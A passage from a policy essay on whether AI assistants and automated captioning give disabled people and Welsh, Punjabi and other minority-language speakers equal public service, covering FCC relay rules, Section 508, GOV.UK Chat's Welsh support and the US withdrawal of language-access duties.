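At 150 words a minute, captions that are 95% accurate get seven or eight words wrong every minute. Many of these errors will be harmless. But if the caption drops "not" from "you do not need to apply again", a claimant may reapply needlessly, and if it adds "not" to "you do need to apply again", she may not reapply and lose a month's money.

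The captions show what the hearing party says, so a deaf caller also gets worse service when the software misrecognizes the accent of whichever clerk picks up. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that systems from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old, and current ones probably make far fewer errors.

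The rule against altering a conversation covers only intentional changes, so software can also defeat its purpose without violating it. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Human captioners also mishear, but they rarely invent fluent sentences when nobody is speaking.

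In May 2024 the same organisations petitioned the FCC to let users switch to a human at any point in a call, to stop certifying automatic-only companies in the meantime, and to finish its quality standards, according to a summary by the fund's administrator (Rolka Loube, *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option*, 2024). Three leading providers supported easy switching.

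Some companies argued that users can already choose a provider that employs human captioners. The organisations answered that nobody can change provider during a call, and that people in prisons and emergency shelters must use the provider the institution picked. One provider suggested that older users might find the option confusing or choose badly. The organisations found this offensive, and replied that the person reading the captions is the first to notice when they are garbled.

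A right to switch to a human helps users who see garbled captions. It helps less with errors that read smoothly, because a user who sees "fifteen" where the clerk said "fifty" has no reason to ask for a human. Captions therefore need independent testing as well. Relay services had numerical standards for answering speed and typing speed but still had none for the accuracy or delay of captions. The FCC proposed in 2020 to define delay as the seconds between hearing a word and seeing it, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Sets New Rates for IP CTS Compensation*. A working group of users, providers and researchers reported in June 2024 that no single measure captures caption quality for everyone, and recommended more research.

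Two companies offer internet text relay with software handling both directions of the call, and only T-Mobile still offers human operators. In January 2026 the FCC asked whether it should require every provider to keep a human option. The FCC's *CGB Announces Comment Dates for Internet-Based TRS Modernization NPRM* (2026) gave the public until May 18 to reply.

The captioning case suggests that a government agency should set a quality standard and give users a right to reach a person before it automates conversations with an AI assistant. Once software handles 85% of the minutes, reinstating human staff means hiring people and reopening call centres. The agency also shouldn't let a contractor that earns more from automated conversations decide who gets a person.

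### Section 508, a duty without a fund

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to build, buy and maintain technology that disabled people can use. It covers websites, forms, kiosks and software. Each agency pays for this out of its own budget, so accessibility testing competes for money with the agency's other work.

Nearly 30 years after Congress wrote the present requirements, compliance is poor. GovExec's *Much of the government’s technology isn’t accessible, internal report finds* (2026) reported that less than 40% of the government's most-viewed public webpages were fully accessible, and that federal technology as a whole averaged 1.96 on a five-point scale. A year earlier, GovExec reported that about half of agencies lacked the resources to test even their most-viewed content, and about half accepted contractors' work without confirming it was accessible. An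 agency could therefore buy an AI assistant that blind people can't use and not find out until they complain.

Reporting an accessibility problem gets it fixed only some of the time. For GAO's *Federal Accessibility*, published on November 19, 2026, auditors posed as members of the public and reported real accessibility problems on the websites of 23 agencies. Fourteen agencies fixed the problems and nine did not. Will (2026), in *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them*, adds that the auditors sent their reports between September 2025 and February 2026 and checked the results in May, when 19 agencies still had not replied. At least ten agencies must therefore have fixed the problem without telling the person who reported it, so a blind user who had given up on a form would have had no reason to try it again.

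The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, was among the nine. GAO cautioned that its test doesn't necessarily represent how an agency handles all feedback, and one problem per agency is too few to rank them. But the auditors described each fault clearly and gave agencies at least three months, and many members of the public would have done neither.

GAO also examined accessibility testing at three departments. Homeland Security generally followed the recommended practices. Agriculture had a 12-year-old policy and no manual to explain it. Housing and Urban Development had a policy but no figures on how much of its technology was accessible. It had lost staff in 2025 and put its plans on hold, and its officials thought it "very likely" that teams had built technology without testing it. All three departments had the same legal duty, so the differences came largely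 from staff and management.

Relay and Section 508 differ partly in their financial incentives. A relay company earns more when a disabled person uses its service, which has led to too many minutes and sometimes to invented ones. An agency under Section 508 only spends more when it serves disabled users, which leads to too little testing. The FCC also supervises only a few relay companies and can refuse to certify them, whereas Section 508 covers thousands of websites run by agencies that nobody can close down. A fund might have kept the accessibility staff at Housing and Urban Development, but it would not have been enough to repair Agriculture's policy.

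State and local governments will soon face firmer accessibility rules. Nordqvist (2026), in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, reports that governments serving at least 50,000 people have until April 26, 2027 to make their websites and apps meet a technical standard, and smaller ones have until April 2028. The rule also covers services supplied by contractors, so a city that buys a chatbot must still comply.

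### Automating the tests

Accessibility testing is expensive, so governments would like to automate it. Many federal, state and local websites use the U.S. Web Design System, a free library of ready-made buttons, forms and menus that the General Services Administration (GSA) maintains. In September 2026 a new team took over the library, and the team's leader announced a plan to "automate as much accessibility testing as possible", according to FedScoop's *A Trump team wants to automate U.S. Web Design System accessibility testing* (2026).

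Matt Henry, a former engineering lead for the library, told FedScoop that software could reliably do only about 30% of the work, because most testing examines how a person using a screen reader or other aid experiences the page. Sheri Byrne-Haber, who founded VMware's accessibility programme, estimated that AI alone detects about half of violations. Critics also objected to how the team had removed contributors and deleted posts. This matters because the library's unpaid testers included people who use assistive technology.

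The case for automation is stronger than the critics allow. In a survey that Will cites, 60 agencies reported testing about 37% of their public websites in the past year but only 5% of their software. Suppose an agency has 100 pieces of software with ten faults each. Experts who examine five of them and miss nothing will find 50 faults, while automated tests that detect 30% of the faults in all 100 will find 300. For 100 websites with ten faults each, the experts would find 370 and the automated tests 300, so which method finds more depends on how much the agency tests now. Before the dispute began, GSA (2026) had itself recommended AI tools for finding and repairing faults.

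Software and expert reviewers find different faults, however. Software is good at detecting a missing label or pale grey text. It is worse at detecting that a blind user hears a form's questions in a senseless order, and it will miss that fault on every page. A manager who sees a clean automated report can then conclude that nobody needs to look. When sites share a library of components, a faulty menu spreads to every site that uses it, though so does a repair. Experts would do the most good by checking the library's components and the few services people depend on most.

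Automated tests measure even less of a chatbot's accessibility. They can check that the text box has a label, but they can't easily check whether a screen reader announces each new answer once or keeps interrupting itself as the words appear. They also can't show whether a person with a learning disability understood the reply.

### What studies of disabled users have found

Research on disabled people who use conversational AI is growing, but most studies are small. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Xinru Tang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind people who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, and who used AI for a range of tasks. They valued the tools but treated all the output as tentative and looked for clues elsewhere. Official assistants also tell users to check the linked page. This takes a blind user longer than a sighted one if the page is long or badly built, so an agency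 that relies on this advice shifts some of its own checking to the people who find it hardest.

Speech recognition for people with speech disabilities has improved with suitable training data. The *Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* gave research teams more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with such disabilities. The best of 22 teams reduced the error rate to 8.1%, about one word in 12. Twelve teams beat the comparison system, an earlier version of Whisper.

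In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that voice assistants, besides getting words wrong, often cut them off because the software mistook a pause for the end of a sentence. After the team adjusted a system using recordings from 91 people who stutter, it interrupted them 79% less often and its word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. Much of the problem came from settings that engineers had chosen for fluent speakers.

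*Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Buse Carik and colleagues, 2025) examines how people with autism and other cognitive differences use AI, based on discussions in 61 Reddit communities. People used it for tasks such as drafting messages and organising their work, and some complained that its replies assumed a typical mind. People who post on Reddit about AI are probably keener on it than most. In *"It's the Only Thing I Can Trust"* (JiWoong Jang and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers strongly preferred a chatbot's advice on communication to a person's. A coach who helps autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable, a concern that an agency would miss if it measured only user satisfaction.

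Sign language remains the hardest form of input. Nina Tran and colleagues (2024) had 23 deaf people control a simulated smart home by signing, by tapping on a screen and through ordinary apps. Participants believed a computer was reading their signs, but a person was. They slightly preferred signing. Even for this narrow task, they used 246 different signs and spelled out 93 other words with their fingers. Questions about benefits would need a far larger vocabulary. Paige DeVries and colleagues (2026) had deaf people who speak compare speech with a touch screen on which AI suggested commands. The study found no significant difference in overall usability, and opinions on each method varied.

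These studies show what can go wrong and that designers can fix some of it, but none tested a government assistant. They also don't measure how many disabled people fail to complete a claim because of an assistant, which functional equivalence would require an agency to know. An agency could find out by asking disabled and non-disabled volunteers to complete the same claim, then comparing how many succeed and how long they take.

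### When disabled users want different things

Disabled people's needs often conflict, so a change that makes a service more accessible to one person can make it less accessible to another. A person with a learning disability may want one short question at a time. A blind person who listens at high speed may find that maddening and prefer the whole form, with headings to jump between. Someone who grew up with American Sign Language may read English as a second language, while a person who lost her hearing at 50 probably can't sign at all. The claimant with the back injury is in this last group, so an agency that spent its budget on sign language would deserve praise but wouldn't help her.

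Under American law, state and local governments must normally give "primary consideration" to the communication aid a disabled person chooses, according to the Department of Justice's *Communicating Effectively with People with Disabilities* (2026). They can't simply substitute one they find convenient.

The FCC is considering letting video relay users change the size, font, colour, opacity and position of captions, according to MeriTalk. A government assistant could similarly let users set its reading level, length and pace, so nobody would have to decide whether short answers are better than long ones.

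Captioning software that waits for the end of a phrase has more context and makes fewer errors, but the words arrive later, and the person on the other end of the line may have started talking again. A setting lets the user choose between speed and accuracy, but it can't remove the trade-off.

They also leave open what happens to people who never change anything, probably most users and especially those who find menus difficult. Suppose a voice assistant treats a half-second pause as the end of a question. Waiting two seconds instead would add 15 seconds to a conversation with ten questions. That is a small annoyance for a fluent speaker, but the shorter wait may stop someone who stutters from asking anything. Most users would probably vote for half a second. Two seconds is the better default, with an obvious way to shorten it, because the agency should consider how much each group loses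 as well as how many people are in it.

A setting is also only as useful as the service behind it. A developer can add a "sign language" button that opens an animated figure that signs badly. In 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the interpreters' world association warned against using such figures for live or complicated information. Some deaf Americans would rather avoid intermediaries. In comments to the FCC, the Accessibility Organizations (2026) asked it to make communications companies offer direct video calls with customer service staff who sign. These calls let signers talk to staff without an intermediary, but they require trained people, which a setting alone can't provide.

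Each new option also adds to the testing. An assistant with ten languages, three reading levels, three speeds and a choice of text or speech has 180 combinations. Agencies won't test them all thoroughly, and they will skip the ones few people use, such as slow speech in simple Punjabi. An agency can reduce the work by preparing one complete answer and checking each simplified or translated version against it for missing conditions, so that users learn the same things about their rights whichever version they choose.

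Finally, a stored preference can reveal a disability. A record that someone wants simple words and long pauses may suggest a diagnosis, and a person claiming sickness benefit might reasonably worry about who will read it. The assistant should ask users what they want changed without asking why, and it can store their answers on their phones rather than in their benefit files.

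## Welsh and the quality of service in a minority language

Unlike a deaf person who relies on relay, nearly every adult who speaks Welsh can use the ordinary service in English, but the law in Wales entitles them to a Welsh service of the same quality. That standard is harder to meet with an AI assistant than with a printed form, because a translator can check a form once, while an assistant writes a new answer each time.

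### Standards in Wales, schemes in London

The Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 made Welsh an official language in Wales and established the principle that public bodies should treat it no less favourably than English. It also created a Welsh Language Commissioner, who regulates public bodies through standards, which are specific duties such as answering a Welsh letter in Welsh. Over 130 organisations follow these standards, according to the Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025).

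A body can challenge a standard as unreasonable or disproportionate, so cost has some influence on what the Commissioner requires. Once the standard is settled, low demand does not excuse a poor Welsh service. The Commissioner can investigate complaints, order changes and impose a penalty of up to £5,000, which is small compared with the price of a chatbot.

Cymdeithas yr Iaith, a group that campaigns for the language, reported in *Drakeford forcing Commissioner to mention rights* (2026) that enforcement actions fell from 261 in 2021/22 to 66 in 2024/25. That year the Commissioner investigated 26% of valid complaints, the lowest share ever. The current Commissioner, Efa Gruffudd Jones, favours "co-regulation", which means working on problems with organisations early. Her office fears that organisations will otherwise concentrate on strict compliance and neglect the quality of the service.

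The fall in enforcement doesn't settle this dispute, because better services would also lead to fewer enforcement actions. Early discussion is useful with AI because an agency can reject a model that writes bad Welsh before signing the contract. But somebody still has to find errors after launch, and complaints won't reveal many of them if users, as in New York, can't tell that an answer is wrong.

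UK government departments have weaker duties. Ministers of the Crown are not subject to the standards, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Most departments therefore write their own Welsh language schemes under a 1993 Act, which requires equal treatment only where it is "appropriate in the circumstances and reasonably practicable". According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in November 2025 that the prison service had published a single report under its previous scheme, and only after a complaint. That month, the Welsh Secretary was asked about applying the standards to all Crown bodies and answered by listing meetings with the Commissioner (Parallel Parliament, *Welsh Language*, 2025).

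A scheme can still produce a good service. The Welsh Language Commissioner notes that the tax authority, HMRC, lets people complete a self-assessment tax return entirely in Welsh through its app. But the quality depends heavily on the department's own enthusiasm. In April 2026 the Commissioner (2026) wrote to ministers about their plans for a digital identity. Officials had assured her that the service would work in Welsh, and she was surprised that the consultation document didn't mention the language.

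### What the Commissioner expects of AI

The Commissioner's 2025 policy treats AI as another way of delivering a service, so the existing standards apply. An English chatbot with no Welsh equivalent breaks them. Using AI to translate official communications without human review is likely to break them too. Organisations should design for both languages from the start and test every system in Welsh before the public uses it.

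The policy also reports that some providers restrict the use of Welsh, deliberately or by default, even though many models can already handle it to a high standard. Some chatbots on WhatsApp begin in Welsh and then say they don't support the language. An agency could therefore buy a model that handles Welsh well and still break the law because a setting restricts its use.

These rules are difficult to apply to an assistant that writes its answers live. The agency is in breach if the assistant works only in English, but when it answers in Welsh, no person reviews the text before the user reads it. The most workable reading is that Welsh speakers should test the assistant thoroughly before launch and regularly review a sample of its answers afterwards. The agency could also prepare approved answers to common questions in both languages. The Commissioner asks for Welsh that is correct and natural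 but sets no minimum score, so each agency has to choose its own.

The Welsh Government can't order a global AI company to improve its Welsh, so it has tried supplying data and funding research. It says it began sharing data with OpenAI in 2024. In July 2026 its minister for the Welsh language said she was writing to large technology companies about AI, and this year's grants include one to Bangor University for Welsh-language data and models (Welsh Government, 2025, on a page it has since updated).

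### GOV.UK Chat in use

Most of Welsh speakers' questions about tax and benefits concern UK departments, so GOV.UK Chat matters more to them than any chatbot a Welsh council might buy. The Government Digital Service tested it in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the smartphone app over four weeks.

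The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope, and its accuracy reached 90%. If both figures describe the same kind of question, about 79% of those questions got a fully accurate answer.

The team opened the chatbot to all users of the app on March 26, 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on May 14, about 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, Civil Service World reported, so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. LITRG, which campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, tested the chatbot in May and got mixed results. In August the Government Digital Service still called it "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

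It is unclear whether GOV.UK Chat answers in Welsh. The launch announcement, the terms of use and the transparency record don't mention Welsh. The Claude model behind it can write Welsh, but a hidden instruction or a filter could prevent that. The team also hasn't published accuracy figures by language.

Responsibility is unclear too. DSIT, the parent department, was still drawing up its Welsh language scheme when the Commissioner wrote in April. Three months later, the government set out to abolish the department.

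### Where an answer in Welsh can go wrong

Suppose GOV.UK Chat accepts Welsh, and someone asks in Welsh whether to claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, now or next week. The answer could be worse than it would be in English for several reasons.

Language models are trained on less Welsh text than English text. Research summarised in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) found that a model's performance in a language correlates strongly with that language's share of its training text. Writing suffers more than reading. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), a small open model scored 36.2 when translating from Welsh to English but 9.1 from English to Welsh. Training aimed at a small part of the network raised the English-to-Welsh score to 25.5. Without that training, a similar model might interpret a Welsh question correctly but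 garble the answer.

Larger commercial models do far better. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, in 30 languages. The score combines how often a model finished a game within the rules and how well it played. The study did not test Welsh, but it did test Irish, which is related to Welsh and also has little text available.

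| Model | English | Irish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model | 65.6 | 40.5 |

The two commercial models scored at least 90% as high in Irish as in English, while GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 62% as high. An agency that chose an open model to save money, or to avoid depending on an American company, might therefore make its minority-language service much worse without noticing any problem in English.

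A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.4 did worse in Romanian than in Irish, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in Spanish than in Irish, though Spanish has plenty of text. AI also translated the games, and native speakers checked only six languages, none of them Irish. Still, *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested Irish grammar directly and also found a weakness. GPT-5 got 73.5% of items right, compared with 90.1% for fluent speakers.

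Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software that splits text into tokens chooses them from common sequences in mostly English text, so it tends to split other languages into more pieces. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in translations of the same news articles. The median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many as English, depending on the software. In a separate test on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Breton, one of the closest relatives of Welsh, needed about twice as many as English.

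If Welsh is similar, an answer of 300 tokens in English takes 600 in Welsh. At $15 per million tokens, the extra 300 tokens cost less than half a cent. The delay is more noticeable, because models generate tokens at a certain rate and GOV.UK Chat's users already wanted faster answers. Serval measured only tokens and made no claim about quality.

Only some GOV.UK pages have Welsh versions. Departments decide which of their pages to translate, and the central team sets priorities by how strongly Welsh speakers need the content, according to the Government Digital Service's *Welsh language on GOV.UK*. The chatbot must therefore often match a Welsh question to an English page and translate what it finds. A search for similar meaning is more likely to miss the right page when the question and the page are in different languages. Even when a Welsh page exists, it may be out of date if the department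 has updated only the English version.

The official Welsh name for Universal Credit is *Credyd Cynhwysol*, but people may use the English name in a Welsh sentence. The first letter of the Welsh name also changes with the grammar, so "an application for Universal Credit" is *cais am Gredyd Cynhwysol*. The word for "now" is *rŵan* in the north and *nawr* in the south. *Beyond Bilingual* notes that the 68 data sets on mixing languages largely leave out differences in place, background and formality.

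If a term is unfamiliar or has several translations, the reader may not know which rule it refers to. When the benefits department built the Welsh version of the Universal Credit website, it found that even fluent speakers wanted to switch to English to check technical and legal terms (DWP Digital, 2018). A Welsh answer should therefore give the official English term beside the Welsh one, at least the first time.

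Few people know both Welsh and benefit law, and an agency needs them to write test questions and mark the answers. Unchecked machine translation is a risky substitute. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined tests for Icelandic and found that machine-translated ones that had not been checked commonly contained severely flawed questions. The Government Digital Service also uses a language model to judge GOV.UK Chat's answers. If that model is weak in Welsh as well, it may miss the mistakes the test is supposed to find.

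### Building models for Welsh

Two projects have trained open models further to try to improve their Welsh. One is UK-LLM, which University College London leads with Bangor University and the chip company Nvidia. It had too little Welsh text, so the team used AI to translate more than 30 million entries from English, as Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) describes. Bangor's language specialists help to check the translations and test how well the model handles changes to the first letters of Welsh words. They can't read 30 million entries, so some translation errors will have ended up in the training data.

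The other project used less text of higher quality. According to Drayson's *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), Bangor published 170,000 matched pairs drawn from Welsh and English versions of parliamentary debates and legislation that professional translators had already produced. Training on part of this collection, along with AI-translated Welsh conversations, raised a model's score on simple science questions in Welsh from 54% to 72%, and on a general knowledge test from 56% to 61.25%.

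These are real gains, but a model that gets 28% of simple science questions wrong in Welsh isn't ready to explain benefits unaided. Its developer, Locai Labs, acknowledges in *Jupiter-N-120B* that the tests were adapted from English ones and recommends human review before anyone uses the model for legal or medical text. Debates and statutes are a good source of official vocabulary, but they don't reliably show how someone types on a phone after losing a job.

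### Measuring the gap with matched questions

The most direct way to compare two languages is to ask the same questions in both. Suppose a team takes 1,000 questions about benefits and has bilingual benefit specialists mark every answer against the law. One question is whether a person with £17,000 in savings can claim Universal Credit. The English answer explains that the limit is £16,000 and that a couple's savings count together. The Welsh answer gives the limit but leaves out the partner, so the specialists mark it wrong. The invented results are:

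| | English answer right | English answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Welsh answer right** | 800 | 20 |
| **Welsh answer wrong** | 100 | 80 |

The assistant scores 90% in English and 82% in Welsh. Using the same questions in both languages makes the eight-point gap easier to measure, because some questions are hard in any language and affect both scores. The margin of error on the gap is about two percentage points. It would be about three with a different set of 1,000 questions for each language, and the team would need roughly twice as many questions to reduce it to two.

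The team can also use the 100 questions that failed only in Welsh to find the causes. First, it gives the model the correct English page and asks each question again in Welsh. If 60 answers are now right, the search had failed to find the right page for those questions. The team then repeats the other 40 questions in Welsh but asks for the answers in English. If 30 of those are right, the model had understood the rule but failed to state it correctly in Welsh. It probably misread the remaining ten questions. Each fault needs a different repair, and buying a better model might not fix the 60 search failures.

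Welsh speakers should write half of the questions from scratch. A test made only of translated English questions leaves out the dialect words and the sentences mixing Welsh and English that real users type, and would probably understate the gap in quality between the Welsh and English services.

An overall accuracy score can't show how well the service works in Welsh. In each row below, 2% of questions are in Welsh and overall accuracy is 90%.

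| English accuracy | Welsh accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 90% | 90.0% |
| 90.6% | 60% | 90.0% |
| 91.8% | 0% | 90.0% |

A service could get every Welsh question wrong and still report 90% accuracy overall, because so few of its questions would be in Welsh. The team behind GOV.UK Chat reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from its app pilot. If 2% of those were in Welsh, there would be only 27, too few for a reliable Welsh score. The actual share may be lower, since the 850,000 or so Welsh speakers in Wales make up little more than 1% of the UK's population.

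A team whose target is an overall score also has a reason to neglect Welsh. In the second row, raising Welsh from 60% to 90% would add 0.6 points to the total, while raising English by one point would add almost a full point and would probably be easier. Only a separate target for Welsh would reward the team for the harder work of improving it.

### Why a bilingual speaker might deserve equal service

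The cost objection is most persuasive as a comparison between minorities. A Welsh speaker who reads English well loses little if the assistant works only in English. The money needed to support Welsh could instead give someone who reads only Punjabi usable answers for the first time. On this view, a government should spend according to need, and Welsh is a low priority.

Most Welsh speakers don't need a Welsh service to understand the rules, but some do. Young children may not have learned English yet, and some people with dementia lose the language they learned second. Others can chat in English but would struggle to explain an illness or a debt in it. The needs of these groups could justify a Welsh telephone line with patient staff more easily than a Welsh chatbot, so full equality needs a different argument.

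People can choose a language freely only if both versions work. If the Welsh answers are often wrong, a sensible person uses English, and the agency records falling demand for Welsh. The Commissioner warned in her letter about digital identity that people who get an inferior service in Welsh are less likely to choose Welsh again. Low use is therefore weak evidence that people don't want a Welsh service. It would be better evidence if the agency had first offered a Welsh service as good as the English one and told people about it.

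In *Equal Recognition* (2014), the political philosopher Alan Patten argues that a state can't avoid favouring some language, because it has to speak to its citizens in one. Fairness therefore requires comparable help for minority languages, in proportion to how many people want it. This gives Welsh speakers a claim even if they all speak English, but it also limits how much help they can claim. If 2% of users want Welsh, a proportional share of a £10 million budget is £200,000, enough to cover the net cost of adding a language, using the invented figure from the broadband comparison. For a language with a tenth as many users, the share would be only £20,000.

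Critics ask why Welsh should get this treatment when Punjabi, which also has many speakers in Britain, does not. Will Kymlicka gave the best-known answer in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), arguing that national minorities have stronger claims than immigrants because most immigrants chose to move. That reasoning is weak for refugees and for people who came as children. It may justify making Welsh an official language, but it can't justify leaving anyone without an answer they can understand.

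The third argument for this expense, the survival of the language, is the weakest. The Welsh Government wants a million speakers by 2050, and people keep a language partly by using it for ordinary business. If an English-language assistant replaces a bilingual clerk, people lose one occasion for speaking Welsh. But schools and families matter far more to a language than tax enquiries do, and no claimant has a duty to fill in a form in Welsh for the good of the nation. Survival is still a fair goal for a government to spend money on.

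The argument from free choice is the most convincing one for an AI assistant, because it explains why the Welsh version has to be as accurate as the English one and not merely exist. A bad Welsh version might be worse than none, since it could mislead people while appearing to respect them. The legislature in Wales has also decided that the two languages should be treated equally. An agency that thinks this costs too much can challenge the standard openly, but it shouldn't save money by letting the Welsh answers get worse.

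A department with a tight budget could launch its assistant in Welsh one topic at a time, starting with the subjects Welsh speakers ask about most, and send other questions to Welsh-speaking staff. It would still have to add the remaining topics, but nobody would get an untested answer in the meantime.

### People with no English to fall back on

The claimant with the back injury reads some English, but not well enough to check a condition in a benefit rule. In the 2021 census, about a million people in England and Wales said they couldn't speak English well or at all. They need a service in their own language to have proper access to it, much as a deaf caller needs captions.

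DSIT makes users responsible for checking GOV.UK Chat's answers. A Welsh speaker who doubts an answer can read the linked English page, though this defeats the purpose of asking in Welsh. Someone who reads only Punjabi doesn't have that safeguard. If her answer leaves out the rule about a partner's savings, she probably won't learn of it until the department demands repayment.

The law protects a Punjabi speaker less than it protects a Welsh speaker. The Equality Act 2010 doesn't list language among its protected characteristics, so she would have to argue that an English-only service indirectly discriminates by race. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees people who write to EU institutions a reply in the same language, as Hakimov and colleagues point out, but only if it is one of the EU treaty languages, which include Irish and Maltese but not Punjabi. American federal agencies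 had a broader duty towards people with limited English until the government withdrew it in 2025.

Giving every language the status of Welsh would be unrealistic, because those million people speak dozens of languages, some with very few users. Each of them needs a correct answer they can understand, soon enough to act on it. For a small language, that will often mean an interpreter. An agency can therefore owe Punjabi speakers fewer features than Welsh speakers. For example, it need not give them a right to every form and letter in their own language. But it can't accept more errors in what it tells them about their money.

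## The United States' withdrawal of its language-access duty

From 2000 to 2025, American federal agencies had a duty to help people with limited English use their services. About 25.7 million people in the country have limited English, according to the Office of Rep. Judy Chu's *Reps. Chu, Meng, Vargas, and Colleagues Demand Answers*. The government withdrew most of the duty in 2025, while AI was making translation very cheap.

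### How the duty worked

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids any programme that receives federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin, but it doesn't mention language. In 1970 the federal education department's predecessor concluded that ignoring people's limited English could be discrimination by national origin, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco was teaching about 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in English without extra help. The Court reasoned that giving children the same books and teachers isn't equal treatment if some of them don't understand English.

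Title VI covers organisations that take federal money, such as hospitals and state benefit offices, but not the federal government's own services. President Clinton filled that gap in August 2000 with Executive Order 13166. According to *Language Access Plans*, a page on the government's former site LEP.gov, the order required every federal agency to write a plan for serving people with limited English. In a November 2022 memo, the Department of Justice also asked whether agencies could adapt their digital communications, which would have included an AI assistant.

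The duty never extended to every service in every language. The department's guidance told organisations to weigh four factors:

1. how many people with limited English the programme is likely to serve, or what share of its users they are;
2. how often they come into contact with it;
3. how important the service is to their lives;
4. what resources the organisation has, and what the help would cost.

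Under this test, a county benefits office owes a Punjabi speaker more language help than a county golf course does, even if the same number of Punjabi speakers use each. A cap on cost per user, like the one in British broadband, can't make that distinction.

The test is vague, so the department's 2002 guidance set a numerical threshold for translation. An organisation had strong evidence of compliance if it translated its vital documents into every language that had enough speakers with limited English among the people eligible for its service. The threshold was 5% of those eligible or 1,000 people, whichever was fewer. A language would therefore qualify at 400 such speakers in a county with 8,000 eligible people, and at 1,000 in a county with 100,000. Smaller groups might still be entitled to an interpreter.

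Martha Sandoval, a Spanish speaker, sued Alabama for giving its driving test only in English. Federal agencies had written rules under Title VI against "disparate impact", where a policy looks neutral but harms one group much more than others without a good enough reason. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private individuals can't sue to enforce those rules. They can sue only over intentional discrimination, which is much harder to prove. The agencies could still investigate complaints and eventually cut off an organisation's funding. Clinton's order gave individuals no right to sue either, so the duty depended on the executive branch's willingness to enforce it.

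### The reversal

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Clinton's order. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance in April.

Attorney General Pam Bondi went further on July 14 in a memo to all agencies, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). She promised to phase out her own department's "unnecessary multilingual offerings" and suspended LEP.gov. She encouraged other agencies to consider which programmes could run only in English, but left the decision to each agency's head. She asked agencies that consider a translation "mission critical" to make it accurate and add a note that the English version is authoritative.

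The memo does not change disability law. An American agency would still have to provide captions for the claimant with the back injury because she has hearing loss, but it would be allowed to provide them in English only.

Bondi argued that language isn't the same as national origin and that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination. She therefore told agencies to stop relying on the disparate-impact rules. She cited, among other cases, *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler*, a 1983 appeals court decision which found that the government could constitutionally give Hispanic disability claimants forms and instructions only in English.

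Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), three members of Congress, objected that the Supreme Court had never overturned *Lau*. Bondi has the stronger argument here, because the majority in *Sandoval* noted that the Court had since rejected *Lau*'s reading of Title VI. But the Court in *Sandoval* assumed that the agencies' disparate-impact rules were valid and decided only who could sue, so the administration's decision to stop using the rules was its own choice.

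Other departments followed. The Treasury withdrew its 2005 guidance on language help, according to PRIA's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections*. In August 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed deleting disparate impact from its Title VI rules. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, opposed the change as arbitrary. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that the withdrawn documents included protections for pupils learning English.

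Bondi had promised new guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026. The department published it on November 12, 2026. It tells agencies to strive to operate solely in English, with exceptions. The public has until January 11 to comment, according to *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026), a notice from a coalition that campaigns for low-income housing. America.gov launched in September, after the old rules ended and before the new guidance came out.

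### Who can still enforce it

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stressed that the order and the July memo apply only to federal agencies and leave the duties of state and local bodies unchanged. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, fourteen state attorneys general argued that a president can't rewrite a law passed by Congress.

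They are right about the statute, but after *Sandoval* only federal agencies could enforce the disparate-impact rules, and those agencies are giving them up. A hospital that stops paying for interpreters may still be breaking the rule, with no federal agency intending to enforce it. A patient could sue for intentional discrimination, but on Bondi's reading she would have to show that the hospital's policy was "unexplainable on grounds other than" national origin, and the hospital could easily point to a budget cut. State laws can fill the gap, but only in states that have suitable laws and choose to use them.

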